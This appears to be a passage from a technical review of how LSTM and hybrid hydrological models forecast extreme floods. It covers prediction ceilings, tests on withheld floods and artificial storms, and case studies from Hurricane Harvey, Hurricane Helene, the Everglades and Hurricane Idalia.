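A catchment responds differently once its soil is full. If the soil has room for 60 mm of water, a 50 mm storm causes no runoff, a 100 mm storm causes 40 mm, and a 200 mm storm causes 140 mm. The share of rain that runs off rises from zero to 40% to 70%. A model that applied the 40% share to the largest storm would forecast 80 mm of runoff, little more than half the true amount.

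Conceptual models have this change built in, because their soil store has a limited capacity. Calibration may set that capacity too high or too low, but once the store is full, extra rain still becomes runoff. An LSTM has to learn the change from storms in which it happened, and those are scarce.

Baste and colleagues tested this in their 2025 extrapolation study by replacing observed heavy rain with larger artificial storms. As the storms grew, the LSTM turned a smaller share of the rain into runoff, which is the opposite of what happens when soil fills up. This did not happen in the hybrid model, which has built-in water stores. Saturation of the LSTM's memory cells, as they approach their limits, explains only part of the result.

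*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physical tests for hydrological models, shows the same weakness in a flood-forecasting LSTM with publicly released weights. The model correctly produced more runoff from a wetter catchment. But in a series of storms up to ten times larger than the largest on record, only 35 mm of 526 mm of added rain ran off. Those storms are far larger than any a forecaster will meet, so the result does not show how large the error would be in a real hurricane. It does suggest that the network learned that wet ground increases runoff, but not that saturated ground sheds nearly all further rain.

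### Responses that a real catchment would not show

A network can also forecast well for the wrong reasons. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined 672 catchments in the United States and Canada where an LSTM had performed well. They measured how the simulated flow responded to an isolated pulse in rain or snow, temperature, or potential evapotranspiration, changing one input at a time. Potential evapotranspiration is the water that would evaporate from soil and plants if the supply were unlimited.

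In more than 70% of the mainly rain-fed catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. It also made water move through the simulated catchment faster. Warm, dry weather dries the ground, so we would expect the real flow to fall slightly. In snowy catchments, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration as a cause of meltwater. Both rise on warm, sunny days, but evaporation removes water and does not melt snow.

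They suggest several likely origins. One is that high flows and warm weather may come at the same time of year, so a network can learn to associate them although neither causes the other. Others are training one network on very different kinds of catchment, missing inputs, and the tendency of networks to learn the simplest pattern that fits.

Such shortcuts cause little error in ordinary weather, when the usual combinations hold. A rare storm may not follow them, for example if it brings extreme rain at an unusual temperature. The journal article on the same work, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, concludes that forecasts may be less robust in extreme weather. That inference is reasonable, but the findings concern the network's responses and do not show how much those responses add to errors at the peak.

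Earlier work was more encouraging. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, looked inside LSTMs trained on two catchments, one of them snowy, and found patterns that matched what hydrologists would expect. Both results can be true, because a network's memory can track a catchment's wetness or snow even if the network responds wrongly to a warm day. The later study is also a much broader test, with 672 catchments.

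However, it compares the network with hydrologists' understanding of how catchments work, and a comparison with measured responses would be stronger. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes extracting the response to rain from both the river's records and the model's output and comparing the two. He adds that modellers also judge conventional models almost entirely by how well they fit the flow record. A conceptual model that conserves water may therefore also get the right flow for the wrong reasons.

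### How much each cause contributes

No published study appears to have measured how much each of these causes contributes to a neural network's error at the flood peak. Peng and colleagues came closest, in a study of hourly LSTM forecasts for 17 US catchments. They estimated together the uncertainty from errors in satellite rain data, errors in flow readings, variability in the training data, and the network's weights.

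The uncertainty due to variable data grew as the flow rose, while the uncertainty due to the model's weights shrank. The main difficulty at high flow therefore seems to be that similar conditions lead to different floods, which fits the conditional-mean argument. Uncertainty about the rain also grew with its intensity in every catchment. Replacing the satellite rain with a product based mainly on gauges and radar improved the forecasts in most catchments.

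These results describe how wide the range of possible flows is, not how many millimetres of a missed peak each cause accounts for. The analysis varied only the weights in the network's last layer, so it may have underestimated the uncertainty from the weights.

The causes are hard to separate because they can produce similar errors. A forecast that is too low may reflect rain missing from the data, a poor flow reading or a fault in the neural network. Peng and colleagues tested their method on artificial flow data with known errors. It estimated the size of the flow errors fairly well when they were 1% or 3%, but at 5% its estimates of both the rain and the flow errors became unreliable. Flow readings in a large flood can easily be off by 5%.

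## Can a network predict a flood larger than any it was trained on?

An LSTM can forecast a flood larger than any in a river's own training record, but the forecast is usually much too low. Its forecasts have an upper limit that depends on its weights, and in a Swiss study that limit was less than half the largest flood in the training data. Hybrid models have no such limit and respond more plausibly to extreme rain, but their measured advantage over LSTMs on real floods ranges from almost none to substantial.

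When one network covers many catchments, a flood can be larger than any training flood on the same river, or larger than any training flood across all rivers.

Hydrologists test extrapolation, or prediction outside the range of the training data, in two ways. They withhold large floods from training and test the model on them, or they give a trained model heavier rain than any on record and see how its forecast changes.

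### The ceiling on an LSTM's forecast

An LSTM's forecast $\hat{y}_t$ is a constant $b$ plus the entries of the hidden state, each multiplied by a weight $w_j$, and every entry lies between −1 and 1. An entry with a positive weight adds most to the forecast when it is close to 1, and an entry with a negative weight adds most when it is close to −1. In both cases it adds less than the size of its weight, so

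$$\hat{y}_t < b + \sum_j |w_j|$$

Suppose a network has four cells with weights of 2, −1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a constant of 0.2. The absolute values of the weights add up to 5, so the ceiling is 5.2. This ceiling is in standard units, because modellers usually subtract the average discharge from the training data and divide by the standard deviation. If the average is 3 mm a day and the standard deviation is 5 mm a day, the ceiling is 3 + 5 × 5.2 = 29 mm a day. More rain can't raise the forecast above that, because rain affects the forecast only through the hidden state.

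Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues derived this ceiling in their 2024 paper on training with single basins, and hydrologists call it the theoretical prediction limit. Real forecasts stay below it because every entry would have to reach its extreme, with the right sign, on the same day. If each entry reached 80% of its extreme, the example network would forecast 24 mm.

Training determines the network's weights, and therefore the ceiling on the discharge it can predict. Training can raise this ceiling, but doing so reduces the training error only on the very few days with extreme floods. All the catchments that share the network have the same ceiling in millimetres per day, so it matters most in steep, wet catchments with very high specific discharge. In a dry catchment, even a 100-year flood may be far below it.

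HBV has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, because the outflow from its stores keeps growing with the amount of water in them. A hybrid model built on HBV has no such limit either.

### Withholding the largest floods

Frame and colleagues set the pattern for tests on withheld floods in 2022. They estimated the return period of each year's highest flow in 498 US catchments with largely natural flow. They trained the models only on years in which the peak did not exceed the 5-year flood, and tested them on years between 1996 and 2014 with larger peaks. They left at least a year between training and test years because their LSTM takes in 365 days of weather and the sequences would otherwise overlap.

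They compared four models:

- an LSTM with 128 cells
- a mass-conserving LSTM, which has to account for all the water it receives
- the Sacramento model, a conceptual model that they calibrated separately for each catchment on the same years as the networks
- the US National Water Model, a process-based model from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)

The researchers could not recalibrate the National Water Model, so they used its published simulations. NOAA staff had calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013 without leaving out any floods. Those years fall inside the test period, so the calibration may have included some of the floods that were larger than any in the other models' training data.

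The score was the average peak error for each range of return periods. The test period contained 1,260 floods with return periods of 5 to 25 years, but only 185 of 25 to 50 years, 91 of 50 to 100 years, and 84 above 100 years. A single storm may account for several floods in the rarest groups.

When Frame and colleagues trained the models on an ordinary run of years, 1981 to 1995, the LSTM had the lowest average error in every group and the Sacramento model had the highest. All the models got worse as the floods got rarer. In the original article's results, the LSTM still did best on average when they withheld the large floods from training, except between the 25-year and 100-year floods, where the National Water Model was slightly better. They concluded that the common worry about neural networks in extreme events was mistaken.

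That conclusion needs qualifying, because the code divided the data wrongly. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) explained in *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* that their code had started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, when the hydrological year begins. They also corrected their description of the training set, which contained only the first 13 small-flood years after 1981 in each catchment, not all of them.

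In the corrected results, the National Water Model had the lowest error for all floods above the 25-year size, including those above 100 years, where the LSTM had led before the correction. The LSTM and the mass-conserving LSTM still had lower errors than the Sacramento model, a conceptual model, in every group. But the errors of these three models grew by similar amounts as floods got rarer, whereas the original article had found that the Sacramento model's errors grew faster. The LSTM's lead over the Sacramento model on unseen floods therefore came from being more accurate to begin with, not from extrapolating better.

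The National Water Model's lead is hard to interpret because its calibration did not exclude extreme floods. Frame and colleagues say its results are not directly comparable with the others and include them for reference only.

### A network that has to conserve water

In an ordinary LSTM, rain can simply disappear, because the gates can shut it out or discard it later. The mass-conserving LSTM prevents this. Each of its cells holds an amount of water in millimetres, and the network updates them in three steps:

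$$m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

$$c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's rain. The input gate $i_t$ divides it among the cells in shares that add up to 1. The matrix $R_t$ moves stored water from cell to cell, and each of its columns also adds up to 1, so the total doesn't change. The output gate $o_t$ sets the fraction of each cell's water that leaves, and the rest stays for the next day. The forecast is the sum of the water leaving every cell except one, which Frame and colleagues call the "trash cell". It accounts for water that never reaches the gauge, such as evaporation.

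For example, suppose two ordinary cells hold 30 mm and 10 mm and the trash cell is empty. The input gate divides 100 mm of rain from a storm among the three cells in shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so they now contain 90, 40 and 10 mm. If the output gates are 0.5, 0.2 and 1, the forecast is 45 + 8 = 53 mm, the trash cell removes 10 mm, and 77 mm stays in storage. With 200 mm of rain and the same gates, the forecast would be 89 mm. The equations set no fixed upper limit on the flow because the water does not pass through a tanh.

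Frame and colleagues expected the mass-conserving LSTM to help with unseen storms, but in the 2022 article it did worse than the ordinary LSTM on the withheld floods. They argue that a constraint can only narrow the range of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it steers training towards a better solution. Errors in the rain data probably matter too, since a mass-conserving network can't correct for rain that the gauges missed.

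Conserving water also does little to constrain how fast a network releases it. *HydroTuring* tested five versions of another mass-conserving network, saved at different points in its training. All five accounted for the rain to within 0.001%, but each failed between two and six of the other physical tests. In one version, doubling the size of a storm increased runoff by 1.17 times the added rain.

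### Hybrid models on withheld floods

A hybrid keeps HBV's whole structure, including how flow depends on storage, so it constrains the response more than water conservation alone does. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the withholding test in 531 US catchments with an LSTM, a hybrid of the same design as the Swiss one, and HBV on its own. They used all the available small-flood years instead of 13 per catchment, which gave 9,489 catchment-years for training and 3,429 for testing.

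Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. The LSTM predicted flood peaks slightly more accurately up to the 25-year flood. Beyond that, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally accurate, and above the 100-year flood HBV was similar too. For the rarest floods, all three had errors close to 60%.

They also trained the LSTM and the hybrid five times each from different random starting weights. For floods rarer than a 25-year flood, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons, the LSTM in three, and the two tied in four. The differences between the models were smaller than the differences between runs of the same model.

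The regional results are more informative about the models than the national averages. In the dry central United States, the LSTM tended to do better. Floods there often come from short, intense storms that run off over the surface, and HBV has no direct route for this water because it passes everything through its stores. In the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods above the 100-year size. The LSTM could not forecast more than 83.9 mm a day, and its highest forecast was 78.9 mm. Seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors in that region had floods above this limit, so the LSTM could not have forecast them correctly however much rain fell.

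All three models underestimated the largest floods, though the hybrid and HBV reached higher flows than the LSTM. Two catchments had received enough rain to explain the flood, but the hybrid's stores released the water too slowly because a parameter that the neural network could adjust each day had reached the limit of its permitted range. In two Oregon catchments, the recorded rain was less than the flow that followed. Either the rain data were too low or the flood included snowmelt that HBV had not simulated, and a hybrid can't add the missing water in either case.

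Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested two versions of an HBV-based hybrid against an LSTM on the same collection of US catchments. The improved version beat the LSTM for floods with return periods of 5 years or more, and its lead grew with the return period. For floods with return periods of 50 years or more, its median NSE was 0.06 higher, and its peak errors were lower in 80% of cases. They suggest that HBV's water balance and storage-driven outflow make the hybrid underestimate floods less than the LSTM does.

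Acuña Espinoza and colleagues debated their paper with Chaopeng Shen, a co-author of the Song study, in the journal's public discussion from August to October 2024. Shen's group had retrained the original hybrid in its own software with five random starts, and each time the hybrid had lower errors than the LSTM for floods expected less than once every 25 years. Acuña Espinoza's group had attributed the differences to random variation, and objected that Shen's group had used weather from the test years to standardise the inputs. Shen replied that this was a minor matter and that the two hybrids performed differently because of the software used to train them.

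They also disagreed about the test years. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues withheld flood years scattered through the record, so the training set included years before and after each test flood. Shen's group trained on the small-flood years from 1995 to 2014 and tested on the unbroken period from 1980 to 1995, which it considered a harder and more realistic test. The LSTM fell further behind in that test. Shen also objected to comparing the median of five LSTMs with a single hybrid.

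Neither side settled the matter, but the exchange shows that implementation affects the result. Song and colleagues also found that the choice of loss function (the error measure that training minimises) made more difference to their improved hybrid than to the LSTM. A hybrid that does no better than an LSTM may therefore have been poorly trained, and the same may be true of an LSTM that does no better than a hybrid.

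### Rare floods after ordinary training

In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) kept the largest floods in the training data, as forecasters normally would. They trained an hourly hybrid model on 1991–2003 data from the US benchmark catchments and tested it on 2009–2018. They compared it with an existing hourly LSTM that combines a long daily history with recent hourly weather.

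Over the whole record, the hybrid and the LSTM performed about equally, with median NSEs of 0.710 and 0.726. On floods above the 100-year size, the LSTM's median peak error was 59.4%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower, at roughly 39%. The hybrid's median timing error was 3 hours, against 5.5 for the LSTM. The LSTM's peak error on these floods is close to the 60% in the test with withheld floods, but the two tests differ too much in time step and method to compare directly.

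The hybrid's lead may not come from its physics alone. The two models used different rainfall records. The hybrid also divides each catchment into many small areas and routes water between them, while the LSTM uses a single average for the whole catchment. Either difference could help the hybrid in a short, local storm.

In a cleaner test of one physical part of the model, Yang and colleagues ran the hybrid with and without a fast route for rain that falls too quickly to soak into the ground. Adding the route barely changed the median NSE (from 0.706 to 0.710) but reduced peak errors for every return period, most of all in small, dry catchments with sharp floods. This supports the earlier suggestion that HBV's slow stores were limiting the hybrid's performance in dry regions. The other test of a hybrid's physics uses made-up rain, so it does not depend on rainfall records.

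### Feeding the models extreme rain

In their 2025 study, Baste and colleagues kept all the floods in the training data and changed the rain in the test to design rainfall, the amount engineers expect at a place once in a given number of years and use to size drains and flood defences. The Swiss weather service publishes these estimates for more than 300 stations.

They chose 25 catchments with a station inside the catchment or within 2.5 km of its boundary, and found 201 days of heavy rain there, ranging from 34 to 139 mm. They replaced the rain on each of those days with the design rainfall for a return period of 50, 100 or 300 years, falling in one day or spread evenly over three or five. They then ran an LSTM and a hybrid model on the altered weather. The storms fell on different dates, so the test covered a range of soil and snow conditions.

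The LSTM, an average of five networks with 64 cells each, could not predict flows above 73 mm a day, which is about 170 cubic metres per second from a catchment of 200 square kilometres. The training data included 66 days with higher flows, the largest of which was 183 mm on a stream in central Switzerland in August 2005. The training procedure went through each of these days 20 times, but they made up only about 0.01% of the data, so raising the limit to fit them would have reduced the total error only slightly.

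The highest forecast in the experiments was lower still, at 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Baste and colleagues tested whether the network could get closer to its ceiling by feeding it up to 1,000 mm a day for three and five days, far more than Switzerland could receive. The forecast never exceeded 60 mm.

The problem appears in the LSTM's response to heavier rain well before that extreme. In the three catchments with the most runoff, the 300-year rainfall was 39% greater than the 50-year rainfall, but the LSTM's peak rose by only 6%, while the hybrid's rose by 51%. Across the most reactive storm in each of the 25 catchments, the rain rose by 43%, the LSTM's peak by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%. The LSTM's response therefore fell furthest short where the flood was largest. In catchments that produced little runoff, its response was reasonable, and it often forecast more flow than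 the hybrid.

#### Gates that shut out the rain

The LSTM's equations help explain why a one-day storm has so little effect. Each day, the LSTM adds $i_t \odot g_t$ to its memory, the product of a gate and a cell input that can't exceed 1. A single day can add at most 1 to a cell, however much it rains. A cell that starts at 0 can therefore reach at most 1 after one day, and tanh(1) is 0.76. After three such days it could reach 3, and tanh(3) is 0.995.

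Once the cell input is close to 1, doubling the rain barely changes it. The gates can make this worse by closing in response to heavy rain. Suppose a cell's input gate has a weight of −0.5 on rainfall and its other terms add up to zero. On a day with rain one standard deviation above average, the gate is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. At ten standard deviations, it is $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$, so the cell receives almost none of the information about the storm that the forecast depends on.

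Baste and colleagues found this behaviour in the trained networks. In most one-day storms, either the input gate kept out the information about the rain or the forget gate discarded most of the memory. They also counted how many cells were full, meaning that their tanh was at 0.9 or beyond. In the one-day storms, roughly 41% to 75% of the cells were full, and the share hardly changed as the rain increased. Even 1,000 mm in a day did not fill them all. More cells filled up in the three-day storms, which fits the arithmetic above, but the five-day storms filled no more than the three-day storms because they spread a similar amount of rain over more days.

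#### Larger networks and more data

Baste and colleagues then tried a larger network and a larger training set. The table gives the results in millimetres per day.

| Model | Training data | Ceiling | Highest forecast | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |
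| Hybrid | Switzerland | none | 144 | 183 |

Both changes raised the highest flow the networks could forecast more than they raised the actual forecasts. With 256 cells and the added US data, the highest forecast almost doubled, but it was only 37% of the largest flow in that training set, a flood on the Medina River in Texas. In the larger networks, each extra millimetre of rain still added less flow than the one before.

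Three changes to the network's training and design did not solve the problem either. Giving extra weight to the largest error raised the ceiling to about 101 mm but did not raise the highest forecasts by as much, and it lowered the median NSE from 0.84 to 0.75. A newer type of LSTM, which uses exponential functions in two of its gates, had a lower ceiling of 66 mm. Replacing the final tanh with a function with no upper limit made training unstable.

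#### How far to trust the hybrid's response

The hybrid's predicted peaks rose roughly in proportion to the rain. That is more plausible than the LSTM's response, but it comes largely from HBV's linear stores. In extreme rain, the output of the neural network inside the hybrid levels off just as the LSTM's does, so HBV runs with fixed parameters.

Saturated ground sheds a growing share of the rain, so hydrologists generally expect floods to grow more than in proportion to rainfall. The hybrid's forecasts may therefore also be too low in the most extreme storms. Its highest forecast, 144 mm, was still below the largest flood in the training data.

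It was also less accurate than the LSTM on real weather. Its median NSE was lower, and its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) at the peaks was larger, at 1.22 mm a day compared with 1.08 for the LSTM on the 201 chosen days with their original rain. An agency that chose between the two on past records would pick the LSTM, and would not learn from those records about the ceiling on the LSTM's predictions.

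The forecasts for the made-up storms can't be checked against measurements, so the experiment can't show which model was more accurate. Baste and colleagues name two more weaknesses. They changed only the rain, although temperature and sunshine also change in a severe storm, so the network received combinations of weather that may never occur. They also applied rainfall estimates for a single point to whole catchments. The heaviest rain rarely covers a whole catchment, so the test storms probably put too much rain on the larger catchments. They present the results as evidence of how the models behave, not as estimates of flood size.

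*HydroTuring* uses an invented catchment, so the true response is known. One test applies a series of increasingly large storms and requires at least 10% of the added rain to run off. In a simple model that conserves water exactly, 56% to 100% of it did. A hybrid based on HBV met the requirement, but the flood-forecasting LSTM did not. The hybrid failed six other tests, however, and in one of them it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. The LSTM ran with makeshift values for some of its inputs, so its failure may be partly due to conditions it was never meant to handle.

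### Why the studies disagree

LSTMs and hybrids mostly perform fairly similarly in tests on withheld floods, but the gap between them is wide in the design-rainfall experiment. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Most of the withheld floods were large for their own river but not for the network. In Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' study, fewer than 3% of the 531 highest flows were between 200 and 400 mm a day, and the ceiling of 83.9 mm affected only a few gauges. An average over hundreds of rivers therefore reveals little about the ceiling. Baste and colleagues deliberately looked for the ceiling, and their clearest examples come from the storms that brought the LSTM closest to it.

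Errors in the rain data also make the models look more alike on real floods. If the recorded rain is far below the true amount, every model will underpredict the flood, and their scores will differ less than their responses to rain do. In the design-rainfall experiment, all the models receive the same invented storm with no rain missing, so their predictions differ only because they respond to rain differently.

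Withholding floods also biases the training data, because it selects years by their outcome. Suppose ten storms each bring 100 mm of rain. Five fall on wet ground and produce 60 mm of runoff, and five fall on dry ground and produce 20 mm. If the 5-year flood is 50 mm, withholding larger floods removes all the wet-ground storms. In the remaining data, 100 mm of rain always produces 20 mm of runoff. A network trained on these data will learn too weak a response to rain, even for amounts well within its training range.

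Training on many catchments reduces this effect, since 60 mm may be an ordinary flood somewhere else. A conceptual model calibrated on the same years has the same bias. The National Water Model did not, which may explain part of its lead in the corrected results. The errors of around 60% on withheld floods therefore probably overstate how badly a model would do after training on all the available data. If the hourly LSTM that Yang and colleagues tested is typical, the overstatement is small, because no large floods were withheld from its training and its error on the rarest ones was still about 59%.

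Withholding floods from training can test a network only on floods that have been measured, so it can't test a storm worse than any on record. Even measured extremes are few, and one study had only 84 floods above the 100-year size. Researchers can make design rainfall as heavy as they like, but there is no measured flow to compare with the forecast. A hurricane that brings record rain to a well-gauged catchment provides both a new extreme and a measured flow, though only for one storm at a time.

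## How accurate have the models been in actual hurricanes and tropical storms?

In the few storms that researchers have studied closely, neural networks mostly matched or beat the physics-based models they were compared with, but they usually still predicted peaks that were too low. Nearly all of these tests used weather data that forecasters could only have had afterwards, so they measure how well a model predicts a flood or surge when the weather is known. A live forecast would also contain the errors of the weather forecast.

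Accuracy also depends on whether the training data include the storm. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) tested a network that estimated flood depth at 5,689 high-water marks from 39 US floods. High-water marks are traces, such as lines of mud and debris, that survey crews measure after the water has gone. Six hours before the peak, the average error was 0.39 m. On 11 floods left out of the training data, it was 0.57 m, no better than predicting the same depth everywhere. The lead times also make the network look better than it would in a real forecast, because they are counted back from the observed peak, and a forecaster does not know in advance when the peak will come.

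### Hurricane Harvey in Houston

Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017. In *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks*, Li, Kiaghadi and Dawson (2020) modelled Brays Bayou, a stream that drains 329 square kilometres of the city's heavily built-up southwest. Their LSTM had only two layers of ten cells. Every 15 minutes, it calculated the discharge near the catchment's outlet from rain gauge readings, without using any earlier flow measurements.

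An LSTM was trained on data from 2007 to 2015, tuned on 2016 and tested on 2017, so its training and tuning data did not include Hurricane Harvey. Harvey's flood peaked at more than 900 cubic metres per second, higher than any flow in those data. The LSTM's peak was 15.6% too low, while the peak from GSSHA, the US Army Corps of Engineers' physics-based model, was 82% too high. Over the ten-day event, the root-mean-square error was 97 cubic metres per second for the LSTM and 183 for GSSHA. The two models were close in three smaller events later that year, and GSSHA did slightly better in one of them.

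The LSTM's result is good for a flood that large, but 15.6% of 900 cubic metres per second is 140, which is more than the entire peak of the flood that Li, Kiaghadi and Dawson used to calibrate GSSHA, 83 in November 2016. They calibrated on one modest event because a single GSSHA run of an extreme storm can take hours to a day. They also adjusted only one parameter, the channel's roughness, which controls how much the bed slows the water. The calibrated value was 0.003, about a quarter of the usual value for smooth concrete, and a channel that smooth delivers water too quickly. They suggest that GSSHA's flow may have oscillated during Harvey because the roughness was too low or because of numerical instability. They also left out infiltration, so no rain soaked into the ground in the model. The 82% error is therefore weak evidence of how a carefully calibrated physics-based model would have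 done.

Much of the difference between the two models doesn't show in their NSE scores. GSSHA scored 0.710 for Harvey despite predicting a peak nearly twice as high as the observed one. The LSTM scored 0.919 for Harvey, its best score for any of the four events, although its errors in cubic metres per second were by far the largest of the four.

The choice of rain gauges mattered more than the choice of network. The researchers trained a separate network on each of 153 gauges in and around Houston and kept the ten gauges with the lowest training errors, nine of which were inside the catchment. The table gives the NSE of a network that used those ten gauges and of one that used all 153.

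| Period | 10 gauges | 153 gauges |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (tuning) | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| 2017 without Harvey | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| 2017 with Harvey | 0.942 | 0.666 |

Through the end of 2016, these networks had performed about the same. In Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the one that used all the gauges failed badly. Li, Kiaghadi and Dawson attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidental patterns in the training data. For example, a distant gauge may rise and fall with the local ones in ordinary rain but not in a hurricane.

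Harvey's rain was also so heavy that water spilled from one watershed into the next. Both models simulate a single catchment and assume that no water arrives from its neighbours, so they could not include the overflow.

Later Houston studies do not always add a second test. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) covers 84 water-level gauges in the Houston area, but the largest storm surge in its Houston data, 1.26 m during Harvey, is in the training period.

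### Hurricane Helene and the Texas flood of 2025

Hurricane Helene caused disastrous floods in the southern Appalachians in late September 2024. In *Hapi*, Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) trained a network on data from 2005 to 2022 to forecast river discharge one to three days ahead in every 5 km grid cell of the contiguous United States. They tested it on January to October 2024, a period that includes Helene and was not used in training.

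Over the whole test period, Hapi had the highest F1 score in 20 of 21 comparisons, covering seven return periods and three lead times, and the highest median NSE at 3,881 river gauges. In Hurricane Helene, it underestimated high flows by more than half at every lead time, though by less than GloFAS, the established process-based global system. Hapi's high flows reached 42% of the reference values one day ahead, 18% two days ahead and 19% three days ahead, compared with 26%, 16% and 12% for GloFAS.

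The reference was GloFAS's own reanalysis, which is a simulation, so these percentages do not show how far the forecasts were from actual river conditions. Hapi also had an advantage over GloFAS because Zhang and colleagues gave it reanalysis weather for the days it was forecasting, including estimated runoff from each grid cell, instead of forecast weather. They therefore describe the result as potential skill.

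Part of the shortfall may come from Hapi's training, which compares the logarithms of the forecast and reference discharge so that rare large values do not dominate. On that scale, forecasting 420 cubic metres per second when a river carries 1,000 adds about as much to the training error as forecasting 3.8 when a brook carries 1. Getting a huge flood right therefore reduces the error only a little. No experiment has isolated this effect in Helene, though, and a shortfall that grows after the first day could have other causes.

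The Texas Hill Country flood of 4 July 2025 was a flash flood rather than a hurricane, and it posed a different forecasting problem. Yang and colleagues describe how heavy overnight rain took the Guadalupe River from low flow to a destructive crest within hours. The worst flooding began in small, steep catchments on a branch without gauges. Yang and colleagues cite the flood as a reason for building their hourly hybrid model, but their test years end in 2018, so they did not test the model on this flood.

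Their national results suggest that such a flood would be hard to forecast. Across 2,831 US gauges, the median timing error for flood peaks was 7 to 8 hours for the National Water Model and 4.5 to 6 hours for the hybrid. On the Guadalupe, errors of that size could be as long as the river's entire rise. Yang and colleagues counted a flood above the 50-year size as captured if the predicted peak was within 20% of the observed one and within three hours of it. The hybrid captured 33% more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159% more than an LSTM that US forecasters have as an operational baseline, so the LSTM captured about half as many as the National Water Model. In some small headwater catchments, the flow predicted by another hourly LSTM could not rise fast enough, and the model severely underestimated the peak.

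A proper test of a flood forecast has to start from predicted rain. *Inunda* (2026) does this for the Texas flood, using a physics-based solver rather than a neural network. It runs a simulation for each of 18 predicted rain patterns and maps the share of simulations that put more than 10 cm of water on each spot. Its Harvey simulation instead uses radar measurements of the rain that fell. The two kinds of test can differ greatly because predicted rain can be wrong. About 12 hours before the heaviest rain in Texas, the US high-resolution weather model HRRR showed a chance of heavy rain in the region but put the maximum in the wrong place and made the area too small, according to *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026).

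ECMWF's network, AIFL, was run on predicted rain for the Belgian floods after Storm Henk. Taccari and colleagues found that its forecasts showed a clear sign of the flood six days before the peak. The early forecasts put the peak at about 50 cubic metres per second and later ones at 60 to 80, while the river reached roughly 57. The forecast issued on 27 December missed the peak because that day's weather forecast had little rain at first and then brought the main rain too late. Some of the errors came from the weather forecasts, so even a network that perfectly predicted the river's response to rain would have made them.

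### Water levels in the Everglades

In managed wetlands, forecasters need the water level more than the discharge. Rangaraj and colleagues compared 17 models at five stations in and around Everglades National Park. They trained 12 on local records and used the other five, foundation models already trained on large collections of time series from many fields, without further training. Each model used the previous 100 days of water levels, flows, rain and potential evapotranspiration to forecast the water level 7, 14, 21 and 28 days ahead.

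The test covered 211 days, from late January to late August 2024. The table gives the results for some of the models at 28 days. The average error is relative to that of Chronos, the best model, and the last column gives the share of extreme days that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Type | Average error | Extreme days caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | pre-trained | 1.0 | 71% |
| NBEATS | trained locally | 2.0 | 31% |
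| PatchTST | trained locally | 2.2 | 17% |
| TSMixerx | trained locally | 4.1 | 66% |
| Timer | pre-trained | 4.4 | 0% |
| Informer | trained locally | 5.4 | 50% |

NBEATS had the lowest average error of the locally trained models but missed more than two thirds of the extreme days.

The score for extremes also has weaknesses. It counts days in the highest or lowest tenth as extreme, so drought matters as much as flood. Like recall, it ignores false alarms. TSMixerx came second despite producing several false alarms and having an average error four times that of Chronos. A forecast that stayed above the upper threshold every day would catch all of the high days and none of the low ones, scoring about 50%. Informer scored between 49% and 51% at every station, so it may have done something similar.

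With 211 test days, each station had only about 21 high days and 21 low ones. Levels are similar on neighbouring days, so these high and low days probably represent just a few episodes. Rangaraj and colleagues did not analyse any storm separately, and the test ended about a month before Hurricane Helene and six weeks before Hurricane Milton.

All the models struggled when the water level changed abruptly. Rangaraj and colleagues suggest that the training data held too few extreme events, or that the models have built-in biases. The models also struggled because they received no weather forecast, and the past 100 days of records can't show that a tropical storm will arrive in three weeks or that operators will open a gate or start a pump in the meantime.

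Rangaraj and colleagues suggest that Chronos may have done best because its earlier training included daily rain and temperature from climate stations across the United States, but they did not test this. The other four foundation models had no such data, and of those, only TimeGPT came close to the best local models.

### Correcting a surge model in Hurricane Idalia

One approach to forecasting coastal flooding keeps the physics-based model and trains a neural network to predict its errors. *StormNet* (Nader, Giaremis and colleagues, 2026) does this for ADCIRC, a widely used model that calculates storm surge from wind, air pressure and the shape of the coast and seabed. StormNet uses roughly the last two days of errors at tide gauges (ADCIRC's water level minus the measured one) to predict the coming errors. Subtracting these from ADCIRC's forecast gives the corrected water level.

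StormNet treats the gauges as a network, connecting two if they are within 500 km of each other and their water levels have a correlation above 0.8. Some of its layers combine information from connected gauges, and LSTM layers then track how the offsets change over time. An error at one gauge can therefore help correct the forecast at a connected gauge.

Nader, Giaremis and colleagues trained the network on 11 storms, tuned it on Hurricane Ian (2022) and tested it on Hurricane Idalia, which reached Florida's Big Bend coast on 30 August 2023. The network was not trained or tuned on Idalia, but three of its training storms, Debby, Helene and Milton, occurred in 2024, so it could not have existed when Idalia struck.

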